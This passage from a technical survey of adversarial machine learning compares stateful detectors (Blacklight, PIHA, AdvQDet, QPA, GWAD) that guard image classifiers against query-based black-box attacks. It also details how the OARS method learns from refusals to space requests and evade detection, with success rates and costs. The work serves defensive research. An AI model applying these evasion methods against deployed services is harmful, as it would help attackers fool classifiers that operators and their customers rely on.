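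Blacklight's secret salts offer little protection against attacks that learn from its refusals. Whatever the salts are, a larger change to the image leaves fewer matching hashes on average, and an attacker can measure this effect from the refusals without reconstructing any hashes.

### Why random disguises do worse

Query blinding also makes requests less alike, but the attacker chooses how much to alter them without knowing how much is needed. If the changes are too small, the requests are still refused, and if they are too large, the model's answers are no longer useful to the attack. Feng and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that the attacks had often escaped detection but then searched without a useful direction.

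The two methods also use randomness differently. In the toy NES example, the two probes along the direction u₁ returned probabilities of 0.202 and 0.198, a difference of 0.004. If the attacker puts the probes ten times as far apart and the slope stays the same, the difference grows to 0.04, but NES divides by the larger distance, so the gradient estimate is unchanged. The attacker knows each probe's random direction and uses it in the calculation.

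Suppose the attacker keeps the original spacing but rotates each probe by a random angle, and each rotation moves the probability up or down by about 0.05. That is more than ten times the 0.004 change the attacker wants to measure. The formula has no term for the rotation, so the whole change counts as an effect of u₁.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. When SurFree kept its usual spacing but replaced refused requests, it succeeded against Blacklight in 79% of attempts. When it also shifted, rotated and enlarged each image at random, its success rate fell to 4%. Replacing refused requests helps little if the answers to the accepted ones are uninformative.

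Wider spacing has a cost too, because the model's slope changes from place to place. Hooda and colleagues derived a lower limit on the chance that a gradient estimate is good:

P(good estimate) ≥ 1 − 2 · exp(−k − (1 + ε) / 2β²)

Here k is the number of probes, ε is the error the attacker will accept and β is the spread of the probes. The limit falls as β grows, but with 50 probes it stays within a trillionth of 100% for any β, so it can't be used to judge the size of the effect. Their measurements, in which larger noise made the estimates less effective, are better evidence. The attacker needs an estimate that is still good enough at the distance where refusals become rare.

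### Six attacks against Blacklight

Feng and colleagues tested four detectors: Blacklight, PIHA, Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. They used six attacks and four datasets, with 100 samples for each combination they tried. Blacklight and PIHA each protected classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The image attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.05 and could make up to 100,000 requests, as in Blacklight's own experiments. The detector ran throughout, including while the attacker searched for the right spacing.

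Against the 2019 detector, which bans accounts, they ran the unmodified attacks across several accounts instead.

The table gives the success rates against Blacklight, with the average number of requests per successful attack in brackets. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a specific wrong label, while any wrong label was enough for the other three.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, resampling only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, full OARS | CelebA-HQ, full OARS |
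|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

All six attacks had failed every time in their standard form. With 100 samples, a measured rate of 50% means the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The CIFAR-10 results are more reliable because Feng and colleagues repeated them with 1,000 images and got success rates of 83% to 99%.

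On CIFAR-10, adjusting the spacing made a large difference to every attack except SurFree. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, which estimate gradients, never succeeded without the adjustment. They need many probes around one point, and at the usual spacing a replacement probe is just as likely to match an earlier request as the probe it replaces. SurFree searches in random directions and can finish quickly, so almost all of its improvement came from resampling. Adjusting the spacing raised its success rate by only two percentage points, and the tests needed to find the right spacing tripled its number of requests.

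NES was the most reliable attack against Blacklight on all three datasets, probably because it uses the model's probabilities. Two probes that are far apart still get measurably different probabilities but may well get the same label, so the task is harder for HopSkipJump and QEBA, which use only labels. A service could therefore make OARS harder by returning only labels, although the results on CIFAR-10 show that this wouldn't be enough by itself.

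Wang and colleagues found that all six OARS attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against undefended models. This suggests that HopSkipJump and Boundary have low success rates on ImageNet because Blacklight still stops a good share of these attacks, rather than because they struggle with large images. However, the experiments may have differed in other ways.

PIHA did no better overall. Attack success rates against it ranged from 46% for Boundary on ImageNet to 100% for several attacks on the larger images. For each of these two detectors and each image dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

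### What the attack costs

On CIFAR-10, NES typically needed about 900 requests against an undefended model and 1,540 against Blacklight. At the $1 to $1.50 that commercial services charge for 1,000 requests, the difference costs the attacker less than a dollar. Feng and colleagues found the largest increase for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, where the attacker would pay about $18 more. (Blacklight's own experiments recorded 12,621 requests for NES on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, but with a different setup, so that figure isn't a suitable baseline.)

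These costs are for successful attacks only. The 27,620 requests for HopSkipJump on ImageNet cost between $28 and $41 in total, but half the attempts fail, and a failed attempt may use all 100,000 requests. An attacker who can use any picture could therefore spend up to about $190 per success. An attacker who needs a particular picture may not succeed at all with HopSkipJump, but could try NES if the service returns probabilities.

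The attacker must also choose some starting values for each new dataset. Feng and colleagues say this took them less than 15 minutes and about 1,000 requests, which cost at most $1.50.

OARS also makes attacks much faster. Li and colleagues estimated that HopSkipJump would take three years on CIFAR-10 if the attacker waited after each refusal for the operator to clear the store. With OARS, the same kind of attack needs about 1,600 requests and no waiting, so an attacker who sends one request a minute could finish in just over a day.

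An attacker loses little from a refusal because Blacklight doesn't ban anyone. An operator could ban customers after a run of refusals, which would make it harder for the attacker to keep sending test requests but would also shut out honest customers who often send near-duplicates.

### Why Blacklight's own tests gave 0%

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the evasion methods in *Blacklight* differ from OARS in ways that explain their failure.

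Some of those methods applied a fixed amount of noise, rotation or extra spacing and didn't adjust it in response to refusals. Another used refusals only to work out Blacklight's settings. The attacker who already knew the settings disguised each request so heavily that no hashes would match. This was far more than necessary, because up to 25 of the 50 hashes can match without the request being flagged.

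Li and colleagues concluded from these tests that an attacker has two conflicting goals, avoiding detection and making progress. The extra requests and the failures on ImageNet show that the conflict is real. But the spacings and disguises they tested either were detected or kept the attack from progressing. They inferred that no intermediate setting would work, whereas OARS searches for one.

They also considered evasion "extremely difficult (if not infeasible)" because every request would have to differ from all the earlier ones. Meeting that condition is easier than it sounds for images with thousands of colour values. Random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to each other, so two random probes at the same distance from an image are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the image. Probes far enough from the image to avoid matching it will therefore usually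 be far enough from one another too, even when there are hundreds of them.

A rejected request gives the attacker information about the detector's threshold. The other mistaken assumption, made by Li and colleagues, was that a rejection is only a loss for the attacker.

An attacker who tests the threshold will almost certainly trigger some refusals, so an OARS attack can succeed and still count as detected.

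### A stricter threshold and other settings

An operator's obvious response is to also refuse requests that are less similar to earlier ones. Feng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by counting two requests as a match when up to 70% of their hashes differed, instead of 50%. In Blacklight's terms, this lowers the threshold T from 25 matching hashes to about 15. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million TinyImages pictures, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

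The attacks adjusted to the new threshold without any change to their code. Feng and colleagues measured the distances between attack requests at three thresholds and found that the requests moved further apart each time the detector became stricter. A strict enough threshold would force the attacker to space requests so far apart that the answers would be useless, but on this evidence ordinary customers would suffer before the attacker did.

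Feng and colleagues also changed how Blacklight makes its fingerprints. They tried quantisation steps of 20 and 100 instead of 50, and windows of 10 and 50 values instead of 20, each time choosing the threshold that kept false positives at 0.2%. Success rates stayed between 80% and 100%, and each of the four new settings had at least one attack that reached 99%. Some attacks did better than before, such as SurFree, which rose from 81% to 99% with a quantisation step of 20. Changing the settings changes the distance at which refusals stop, but the attacker measures that distance anyway.

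### Other hashes and two detectors at once

Feng and colleagues replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two perceptual hashes, pHash and Facebook's PDQ, which are meant to recognise a picture after much larger changes. They left the rest of Blacklight as it was. NES with OARS still succeeded in 99% of attempts against the pHash version and 96% against the PDQ version. Feng and colleagues don't give false positive rates for these versions or results for the other attacks, so this is only a preliminary test of perceptual hashes.

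They also ran Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10. The two detectors compare images in different ways, so one might catch requests that the other misses.

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

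For most attacks, the pair was only slightly harder to evade than the better detector alone. The attacker sees a single refusal and doesn't need to know which detector caused it. Requests spaced widely enough to evade the stricter detector will often evade the other one too. HopSkipJump's success rate fell the most, to nine percentage points below its rate against PIHA alone, and its successful attacks needed an average of 3,159 requests.

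The combination also inconveniences more customers. It refuses a request if either detector finds a match, so its false positive rate is at least as high as either detector's alone.

### Hiding the refusals

If refusals leak information, the operator could try to conceal them. This could also protect customers' privacy, since a refusal can reveal that another customer recently submitted the same picture. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that simulated customers had already submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. Blacklight refused every image in the first group and none in the second, so the test identified all 2,000 correctly.

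The snooper must already have a copy of the picture, or something very close to it, and can learn only about requests made since the operator last cleared the store. A separate store for each account would prevent this snooping, but attackers could then evade detection by switching accounts again.

A detector can hide a refusal by returning a random label or noisy probabilities. Feng and colleagues considered this but didn't test it. They expect that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution. For example, repeating a request might reveal them if the label keeps changing.

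Random labels also give attackers a new way to get a picture misclassified without altering it. If someone sends the same picture twice, the detector flags the second copy and the service gives it a random label. With ten classes, that label is wrong nine times out of ten, which could be enough to get a banned picture past a filter. An innocent customer who resends a picture could also get a wrong label, with no sign of an error.

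When a request matches an earlier one, the service can avoid random errors by returning the answer it stored for the earlier request. This hides the match poorly if the service returns probabilities, because two different images would rarely get exactly the same numbers. If the service returns only labels, a repeated answer looks like any other, and the attacker would have to find a less direct way to measure the threshold.

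Later detectors try to make the requests harder to disguise or look for other signs of an attack. Wang and colleagues report that their trained encoder reduced the success rate of all six OARS attacks to 0%. Li, Zhang and colleagues examine how each request relates to the earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a check on the model's probabilities so that the similarity threshold can be stricter. The Blacklight paper had also reported a 0% success rate before anyone designed an attack like OARS, and Ali and colleagues have since found weaknesses in several detectors whose designers claimed complete robustness.

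## Other image features: perceptual hashes and trained encoders

OARS succeeds because requests can differ enough to avoid a match in Blacklight and still be similar enough to be useful to the attacker. An operator could keep Blacklight's shared store but replace its fingerprints with features that change less when an attacker alters the image. PIHA does this with a perceptual hash based on colour and texture, and AdvQDet with a neural network trained to recognise altered copies.

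Any such replacement must still match an attacker's altered versions of one picture to each other without matching different ordinary pictures, even ones that look alike.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* treats the hashes in these detectors as quick approximations of a measure that would take too long to compute. The full measure takes every small window of one picture, compares it with every window of the other, and keeps the smallest distance. With the 3,053 windows that Blacklight uses for a CIFAR-10 image, that would take 9.3 million comparisons for each pair of pictures. A practical detector samples r of the N windows instead. If α pairs of windows share the smallest distance, the chance of missing them all is roughly

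p = (1 − r/N)^α

With 50 sampled windows, p is about 10% for 140 such pairs, 50% for 42 and 92% for five. The formula counts a pair as found when the sample includes one of its windows, so it suits detectors that tend to pick the same windows from both pictures, as Blacklight does. The feature extractor is therefore open to the same kind of attack as the classifier it protects. An attacker can make small changes all over a picture until few windows match closely, and the approximation would then no longer rate the two requests as similar, although the full measure still would.

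### PIHA's hash of hue and texture

Online services use perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ to check customers' pictures against a database of known illegal ones (*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, 2024). In *PIHA*, Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) proposed a perceptual hash for detecting query-based attacks.

According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA first blurs the picture slightly with a low-pass filter, which removes some fine noise by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 pixels around it. It then converts the colours from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness, and keeps only the hue. Next it adds up the hue values in each block of 7 × 7 pixels. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 1,024 of these blocks, while a CIFAR-10 image has room for only 16 whole ones.

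The last step, called local binary patterns, compares each block's total with those of its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour whose total is at least as large and a 0 for each whose total is smaller. Suppose a block has a total of 50 and its neighbours, clockwise from the top left, have totals of 52, 49, 61, 50, 47, 55, 58 and 44. The code is then 10110110. Adding ten to all nine totals would leave the code unchanged. Raising only the central block's total to 51 would change the fourth digit, because that neighbour's total is 50.

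PIHA compares hashes by their Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ. In the configuration Feng and colleagues tested, it refuses a request if the nearest stored hash differs at no more than 5% of positions. All customers share one store of hashes, as with Blacklight.

PIHA tolerates changes that defeat Blacklight because it uses hue. Adding the same amount to a pixel's red, green and blue values, or multiplying all three by the same factor, doesn't change its hue unless a value reaches the end of the scale. A slightly brighter copy of an image should therefore keep almost the same hash.

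Grey has no hue, and software usually records its hue as zero, so a hue-only hash would be identical for every black-and-white photograph, scanned page and X-ray. Hue is also unstable for colours close to grey. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 120 and 121 counts as blue, but one with 121, 120 and 120 counts as red. Feng and colleagues mention that PIHA can also use YCbCr, a colour space with a brightness channel, which could avoid the problem with grey pictures.

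### PIHA against unmodified attacks

Feng and colleagues tested PIHA against the standard versions of the six attacks from their OARS experiments, ending each attempt at the first refusal. HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary never succeeded. Square succeeded in 29% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 28% on ImageNet and 23% on CelebA-HQ, usually after about three requests. Blacklight had stopped all of these attacks.

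The results for NES are more surprising. The attack failed on CIFAR-10 but succeeded in 14% of attempts on ImageNet and 39% on CelebA-HQ. Successful attempts took an average of 9,283 requests on ImageNet and 7,894 on CelebA-HQ. One refusal would have ended an attempt, so PIHA must have failed to match thousands of nearly identical requests. Feng and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but unstable hues could explain it, and so could large plain areas, where neighbouring blocks have nearly equal totals and faint noise can change many digits of the hash.

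Random shifts, rotations and enlargements didn't help attackers much. With them, Square's success rate against PIHA was 35% on CIFAR-10, 22% on ImageNet and zero on CelebA-HQ, compared with 33%, 25% and 14% against Blacklight. SurFree succeeded in 2% of attempts against PIHA on CIFAR-10, and every other combination failed. NES had sometimes succeeded without the alterations but never did with them, so they probably disrupted the attack more than they hid it. PIHA was about as vulnerable to OARS as Blacklight was.

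### Adapting CLIP to recognise altered copies

Wang and colleagues based AdvQDet on CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. AdvQDet uses only CLIP's image encoder, which turns each picture into a vector of 512 numbers. Training on captions teaches CLIP to represent what a picture shows, but a detector also has to distinguish between different pictures of the same thing.

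Wang and colleagues adapted CLIP with prompt tuning. The encoder represents a picture as a series of vectors called tokens, and they added 20 tokens to every picture's series. Training changed only these 20 tokens, which takes far less training than changing the whole network and keeps most of what CLIP has learned.

The training data came from ImageNet, in batches of 1,024 pictures. Each picture was randomly altered twice, following a standard method called SimCLR, which makes copies by operations such as cropping and recolouring. For a pair of copies i and j, the contrastive loss is

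L(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum covers the other altered pictures in the batch, including j. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss emphasises the most similar pictures.

For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch has only two other pictures, whose similarities to i are 0.2 and 0.1. If i and j have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.001. If it is 0.3, the loss is 0.41. Like the 2019 encoder's loss, this one brings matching copies together and pushes unrelated pictures apart.

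Copies made by cropping and recolouring don't prepare the encoder for an attacker who designs changes to fool it. Wang and colleagues therefore altered both copies again, using five steps of projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255. They applied the same loss to these adversarial copies and gave the two losses equal weight:

L_total = 0.5 · L(clean copies) + 0.5 · L(adversarial copies)

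The 2019 encoder learned only from ordinary image alterations and only on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained their encoder once, on ImageNet, and used it for every dataset.

AdvQDet compares each new request's vector with those of past requests from all customers. It flags the request if any similarity is above a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.95 for small images and 0.90 for larger ones.

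### Detection within five requests

The main experiment covered seven attacks and five datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet, and collections of flower and pet photographs. The attacks were the six Feng and colleagues had used plus ZOO, an older score-based attack that estimates a gradient from small changes to the image. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 100 from each of the other datasets, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 requests.

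On average, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three requests and 99% within five. Blacklight detected 49% and 50%, and PIHA 32% and 39%. The table gives the average number of requests up to the first flag on ImageNet.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Blacklight | PIHA | AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 238 | 229 | 3.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 74% | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| NES | 99% | 3.1 | 267 | 2.5 |
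| QEBA | 59% | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Square | 100% | 2.0 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| SurFree | 100% | 9.0 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| ZOO | 75% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

AdvQDet often flagged an attack at the second request, the earliest point at which a detector that compares requests can do so. Most attacks begin with the original picture, then send a starting image and the first working requests. AdvQDet could often match these early requests, even when they were too different for Blacklight to match.

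Detection rates within five requests understate how well Blacklight worked. It almost never detected HopSkipJump, QEBA or SurFree that early, but it flagged them after 7 to 11 requests on average, and none of them succeeded. Only Boundary succeeded against Blacklight, in 4% of attempts on ImageNet, 15% on flowers and 3% on pets. Up to 30% of Square attacks succeeded against PIHA. No attack succeeded against AdvQDet on any dataset, so it also beat Blacklight on attack success rate, but by a much smaller margin.

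### False alarms between similar classes

Wang and colleagues discuss false positives only in theory, arguing that natural pictures are spread out enough for a strong encoder to separate them from attacks. Ali and colleagues measured the false positive rate and found that this isn't true of traffic signs. They counted a false positive when a picture of one sign matched a picture of a different sign from GTSRB.

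| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Pedestrians | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

AdvQDet uses a threshold of 0.95 for this dataset, so the right-hand column is the fairer test. Even at that threshold, nearly three-quarters of the pictures of one speed limit sign matched a picture of another kind of sign. The count leaves out matches between two photographs of the same kind of sign, which would also be false alarms if ordinary customers had sent the photographs.

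Ali and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere at a threshold of 0.90. On ImageNet, where AdvQDet itself uses this threshold, the rate was 58% for great white sharks, 30% for grey whales and 6% for lemons. Each figure comes from 50 pictures, and Ali and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes didn't have high rates. Among medical pictures, 97% of those showing basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched a picture of a non-cancerous condition. If a service returned the stored answer for the matching picture, as Wang and colleagues suggest, it could tell someone with cancer that the mark on their skin was harmless.

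The training method probably contributes to these errors. The loss pushes different pictures apart, but a random batch from ImageNet will rarely include two pictures as alike as a 30 sign and an 80 sign. Training on altered copies also makes the encoder ignore small differences, which may include the digits on the sign. Ali and colleagues suggest retraining the added tokens on the pictures a service receives. The operator could also raise the threshold, but that would make it easier for attackers to avoid detection, and Wang and colleagues don't report how detection changes with the threshold.

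### When the attacker knows the encoder

AdvQDet stopped all six OARS attacks because it flagged them after about three requests on average, too few for them to find the right spacing. When Ali and colleagues ran the OARS version of Square for 700 requests per picture, the detector typically flagged all but the first three, which the attack used while still adjusting its spacing.

An attacker could also study the encoder directly, since anyone can download CLIP. Wang and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who has the original CLIP encoder but not the 20 added tokens. After each step of the query-based attack, this attacker used ten steps of projected gradient descent to make CLIP encode the next request differently. These steps run on the attacker's own computer and use no requests. On ImageNet, AdvQDet still gave the first 50 requests high similarity scores.

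A stronger attacker also knew the added tokens and could attack the finished detector directly. The similarity scores fell slightly, but at least one exceeded the threshold within the first five requests. Adding more tokens made detection more likely in both tests.

These tests show that AdvQDet detects such attacks early, but not that it stops them. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as detected after a single flag and plotted only the first 50 requests. They say the attacks on the finished encoder took about 100 times as many requests to converge, but they don't give a success rate or the share of requests that went unflagged. Both attackers made only small changes to the picture, whereas Ali and colleagues later got past AdvQDet by surrounding part of the target picture with borders from unrelated photographs.

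### How the three compare with each other

| | Blacklight | PIHA | AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 50 hashes of short runs of colour values | Pattern of hue across blocks | 512 numbers from an adapted CLIP encoder |
| Slightly brighter copy | Often missed | Should match, unless colours are near grey | Trained to match |
| False alarms measured | 0.37% on random ImageNet pictures; 1.74% to 31.68% on video frames | 23.66% on video frames | 0.5% to 72.6% on seven kinds of traffic sign |
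| Search | 50 look-ups | Nearest stored hash | Nearest stored vector |
| Attacker can compute the features without sending requests | No, because the salts are secret | Yes, if the settings are known | Only approximately, unless the added tokens leak |

The false positive rates were measured on different kinds of pictures, so they don't give a reliable ranking. AdvQDet has no published rate for video frames, but its encoder is trained to match cropped and recoloured copies, so it will probably match successive frames too.

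AdvQDet needs about as much storage as Blacklight. Each vector takes 2 KB, or 1 KB at lower precision, compared with 1.6 KB for a Blacklight fingerprint. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing 100 requests from each of a million customers would take about 190 GB, or 95 GB at the lower precision.

Searching the stored vectors is harder. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, comparing one vector with a million others took 8.3 milliseconds, or 2.6 milliseconds at the lower precision. Wang and colleagues consider this manageable for a service with a million customers, but if each customer made 100 requests, the service would have to search 100 million vectors. If the time grew in proportion, each check would take between 0.26 and 0.83 seconds on one card, plus the time to run CLIP on the new picture. Blacklight avoids this problem by using table look-ups, but PIHA and AdvQDet have to find approximate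 matches. Hooda and colleagues found PIHA so slow on ImageNet that they measured its false positives on 100,000 pictures and extrapolated to a million.

Wang and colleagues suggest several approximate search methods, which can find similar vectors without checking every one. But these methods can miss a close match, which might give an attacker another weakness to exploit.

Secrecy matters most when the attacker has plenty of computing power. Against Blacklight, an attacker has to send a request to find out whether it matches. Hooda and colleagues' description of PIHA includes no secret value, so an attacker who knows the settings could calculate each hash in advance and send only requests that won't match their own earlier ones. Against AdvQDet, an attacker could train similar tokens on ImageNet and use the result in place of the real encoder. The operator could train new tokens from time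 to time, but would then have to clear the store or re-encode the stored pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* returns to Blacklight's approach and keeps the randomness in its hashes secret.

### Using CLIP to judge single pictures

Other recent detectors use CLIP but don't compare requests. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) adds a small trainable network and learned text prompts to CLIP, then trains the detector to label individual face pictures as clean or adversarial. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares each picture's vector with a fixed set of text prompts, based on the finding that adversarial pictures gather in one region of CLIP's vector space.

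This second method depends on CLIP's vectors changing when someone attacks a picture, whereas Wang and colleagues trained AdvQDet to keep them the same. A service that used both kinds of detection would therefore need to run both the original encoder and the adapted one. Using both could help against substitute-model attacks, because a single-picture detector can examine a finished adversarial example on its own.

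## Judging sequences of requests instead of pairs

Blacklight, PIHA and AdvQDet each refuse a request because it resembles one earlier request. A single comparison is weak evidence, because honest requests can match too and an attacker using OARS can keep the similarity of almost every pair just below the threshold. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the OARS version of NES on an ImageNet picture, it succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 requests, 97.4% of which went unflagged. Few honest customers would send thousands of loosely similar versions of one picture, so the whole sequence is better evidence of an attack than any one pair.

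### Linking related requests in a graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), treats each request as a point in a graph. When a new request arrives, QPA finds the most similar earlier one and links the two if they are similar enough. The link's weight is the share of hash values the two requests have in common. QPA normally uses PIHA's hashes, but it uses Blacklight's for MNIST's greyscale digits.

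The threshold for a link can be much looser than a threshold for refusing a request, because a link alone has no consequences. The operator starts the graph with about 1,000 ordinary images and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the similarities among them. In one ImageNet test, 84% of ordinary requests had no link to any other.

Each new request adds at most one link, so every connected group is a tree. A typical attack sends a cluster of probes around the current image, then moves to a new image and probes around that one.

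QPA scores each group by adding up the weights of its links. An average would be a poor measure because OARS lowers the similarity of every pair. Suppose an attack sends 100 requests, joined by 99 links with a similarity of 0.4, while two frames of a video are linked at 0.95. The video has the higher average, but the attack's total is 99 × 0.4 = 39.6, compared with 0.95 for the video.

To decide whether the highest score is unusual, QPA uses Grubbs's test, a standard check for outliers:

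G = (Y_max − Ȳ) / s

Y_max is the highest score, Ȳ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. The group is an outlier if G exceeds

((N − 1) / √N) · √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

where N is the number of groups and t is a cut-off from the t-distribution. QPA sets it so that the test wrongly finds an outlier about 1% of the time, then repeats the test until it finds no more.

If 19 groups score 1 and one scores 40, the mean is 2.95, the standard deviation is 8.72 and G is 4.25. The cut-off for 20 groups is 2.88, so QPA flags the group that scored 40. But if five of the 20 groups scored 40, G would be only 1.69 and QPA would flag none of them. QPA can therefore miss several simultaneous attacks unless there are many more ordinary groups.

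### Telling an attack from a long video

A long video can also have a high total, so QPA passes the outliers to a second test, based on the shape of the group. This test uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between points. Such networks usually take numbers attached to the points, but QPA's numbers are attached to the links. QPA therefore redraws the graph so that each link becomes a point, and joins two of these points if the original links shared a request. The network, which is small and has three graph layers, then classifies the group as an attack or ordinary traffic.

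The network examines only groups with more than 15 requests, because smaller groups have too little structure. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained it separately for each dataset, using five sequences from each attack.

In tests with HopSkipJump, removing the network raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.3%. Removing the threshold for links raised it to 1.3% on the three datasets where detection still worked. On ImageNet, detection failed completely without the threshold because ordinary requests joined the attack's group.

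QPA keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to a database on disk. Every 24 hours it deletes everything and starts again with ordinary images. On a 128-core server, it averaged 1.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 request and 14.5 milliseconds per ImageNet request. It was 3 to 11 times faster than Blacklight in the same tests, mainly because it compared each request with fewer earlier ones.

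### QPA beside Blacklight and PIHA

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the three detectors in streams where 1% of requests belonged to an attack. The table shows coverage of the standard attacks on CIFAR-10, and the success rate of the OARS versions against QPA.

| Attack | Coverage, Blacklight | Coverage, PIHA | Coverage, QPA | OARS success against QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
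| Square | 99% | 96% | 100% | 20% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 97% | 89% | 5% |
| QEBA | 95% | 97% | 76% | 18% |
| SurFree | 7% | 53% | 81% | 6% |
| Boundary | 21% | 75% | 94% | 0% |

QPA's main advantage is against Boundary and SurFree, whose requests are often too far apart for the other detectors to match. The advantage was larger on ImageNet, where QPA flagged 99% of the requests in both attacks and Blacklight flagged 3% and 5%. But on CIFAR-10, QPA missed more HopSkipJump and QEBA requests than Blacklight did. It also had a higher false positive rate in four of the six CIFAR-10 tests, up to 0.18% compared with 0.04% for Blacklight.

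Across four datasets, OARS attacks succeeded in an average of 4.1% of attempts against QPA, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA. All 18 Blacklight figures for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ are identical to those Feng and colleagues had published. They were probably copied, so the comparison may not use exactly the same conditions. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

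OARS spaces requests further apart to reduce refusals, but QPA judges the whole group, so a wider gap between two requests may have no effect. A request would stay out of the group only if it differed from the earlier ones about as much as most ordinary pictures differ from each other. The OARS version of NES stopped after 614 requests against QPA because it could not find a usable spacing.

QPA is weakest at the start of an attack. It first flagged an attack after an average of 20 requests, compared with five for the other two detectors. Square and QEBA had their best results on CIFAR-10 because they can fool the model on some pictures within ten requests, before QPA has a group large enough to judge.

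QPA also had far fewer false alarms on video, flagging 0.23% of the YouTube Faces frames in the test where Blacklight flagged 31.68%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that movement and changes of angle break the frames into several scattered groups, whereas attack requests form one dense group. They did not test video from a fixed camera, which would have much less of this variation.

### The angle between successive changes

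QPA still depends on measuring how similar two images are. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how each request changes from the last instead. Their detector, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), calculates the change between successive requests, δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and then the cosine of the angle between two successive changes. They call this the delta similarity:

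DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ · ‖δᵢ‖)

It is 1 if both changes go in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if the second reverses the first.

Suppose an image has three colour values and HopSkipJump sends three probes, each raising a different value by one. Relative to the current image, the probes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The changes from each probe to the next are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so DS = −1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5. Real probes give almost the same result because their random offsets are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

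NES sends its probes in opposite pairs, so three consecutive probes might be (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The changes between them are (−2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which gives DS = −2 / (2 × √2) ≈ −0.71.

The picture being attacked and the size of the probes both cancel out of this calculation. If an attacker makes every probe ten times larger, the angles stay the same, so the wider spacing that OARS uses does not hide an attack from GWAD.

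Ordinary pictures also have an average DS of about −0.5, because two successive changes always share the middle picture. But their values vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.39 on CIFAR-10, while an attack's values cluster at one or a few points. GWAD therefore has to consider many values together, so it sorts the last 256 into a histogram with 201 bins. A small neural network then classifies the histogram as ordinary traffic or one of six known attacks.

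According to the supplement to *Mind the Gap*, the training set contained 1,500 histograms from each attack, made from only ten pictures. Park and colleagues represented ordinary traffic with random numbers from four normal distributions instead of real requests. When tested on ImageNet, a network trained on CIFAR-10 still detected at least 99.4% of the histograms from each of the six attacks. On CIFAR-10, it also detected QEBA and SurFree every time, though neither was in its training set.

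### GWAD's false alarms and adaptive tests

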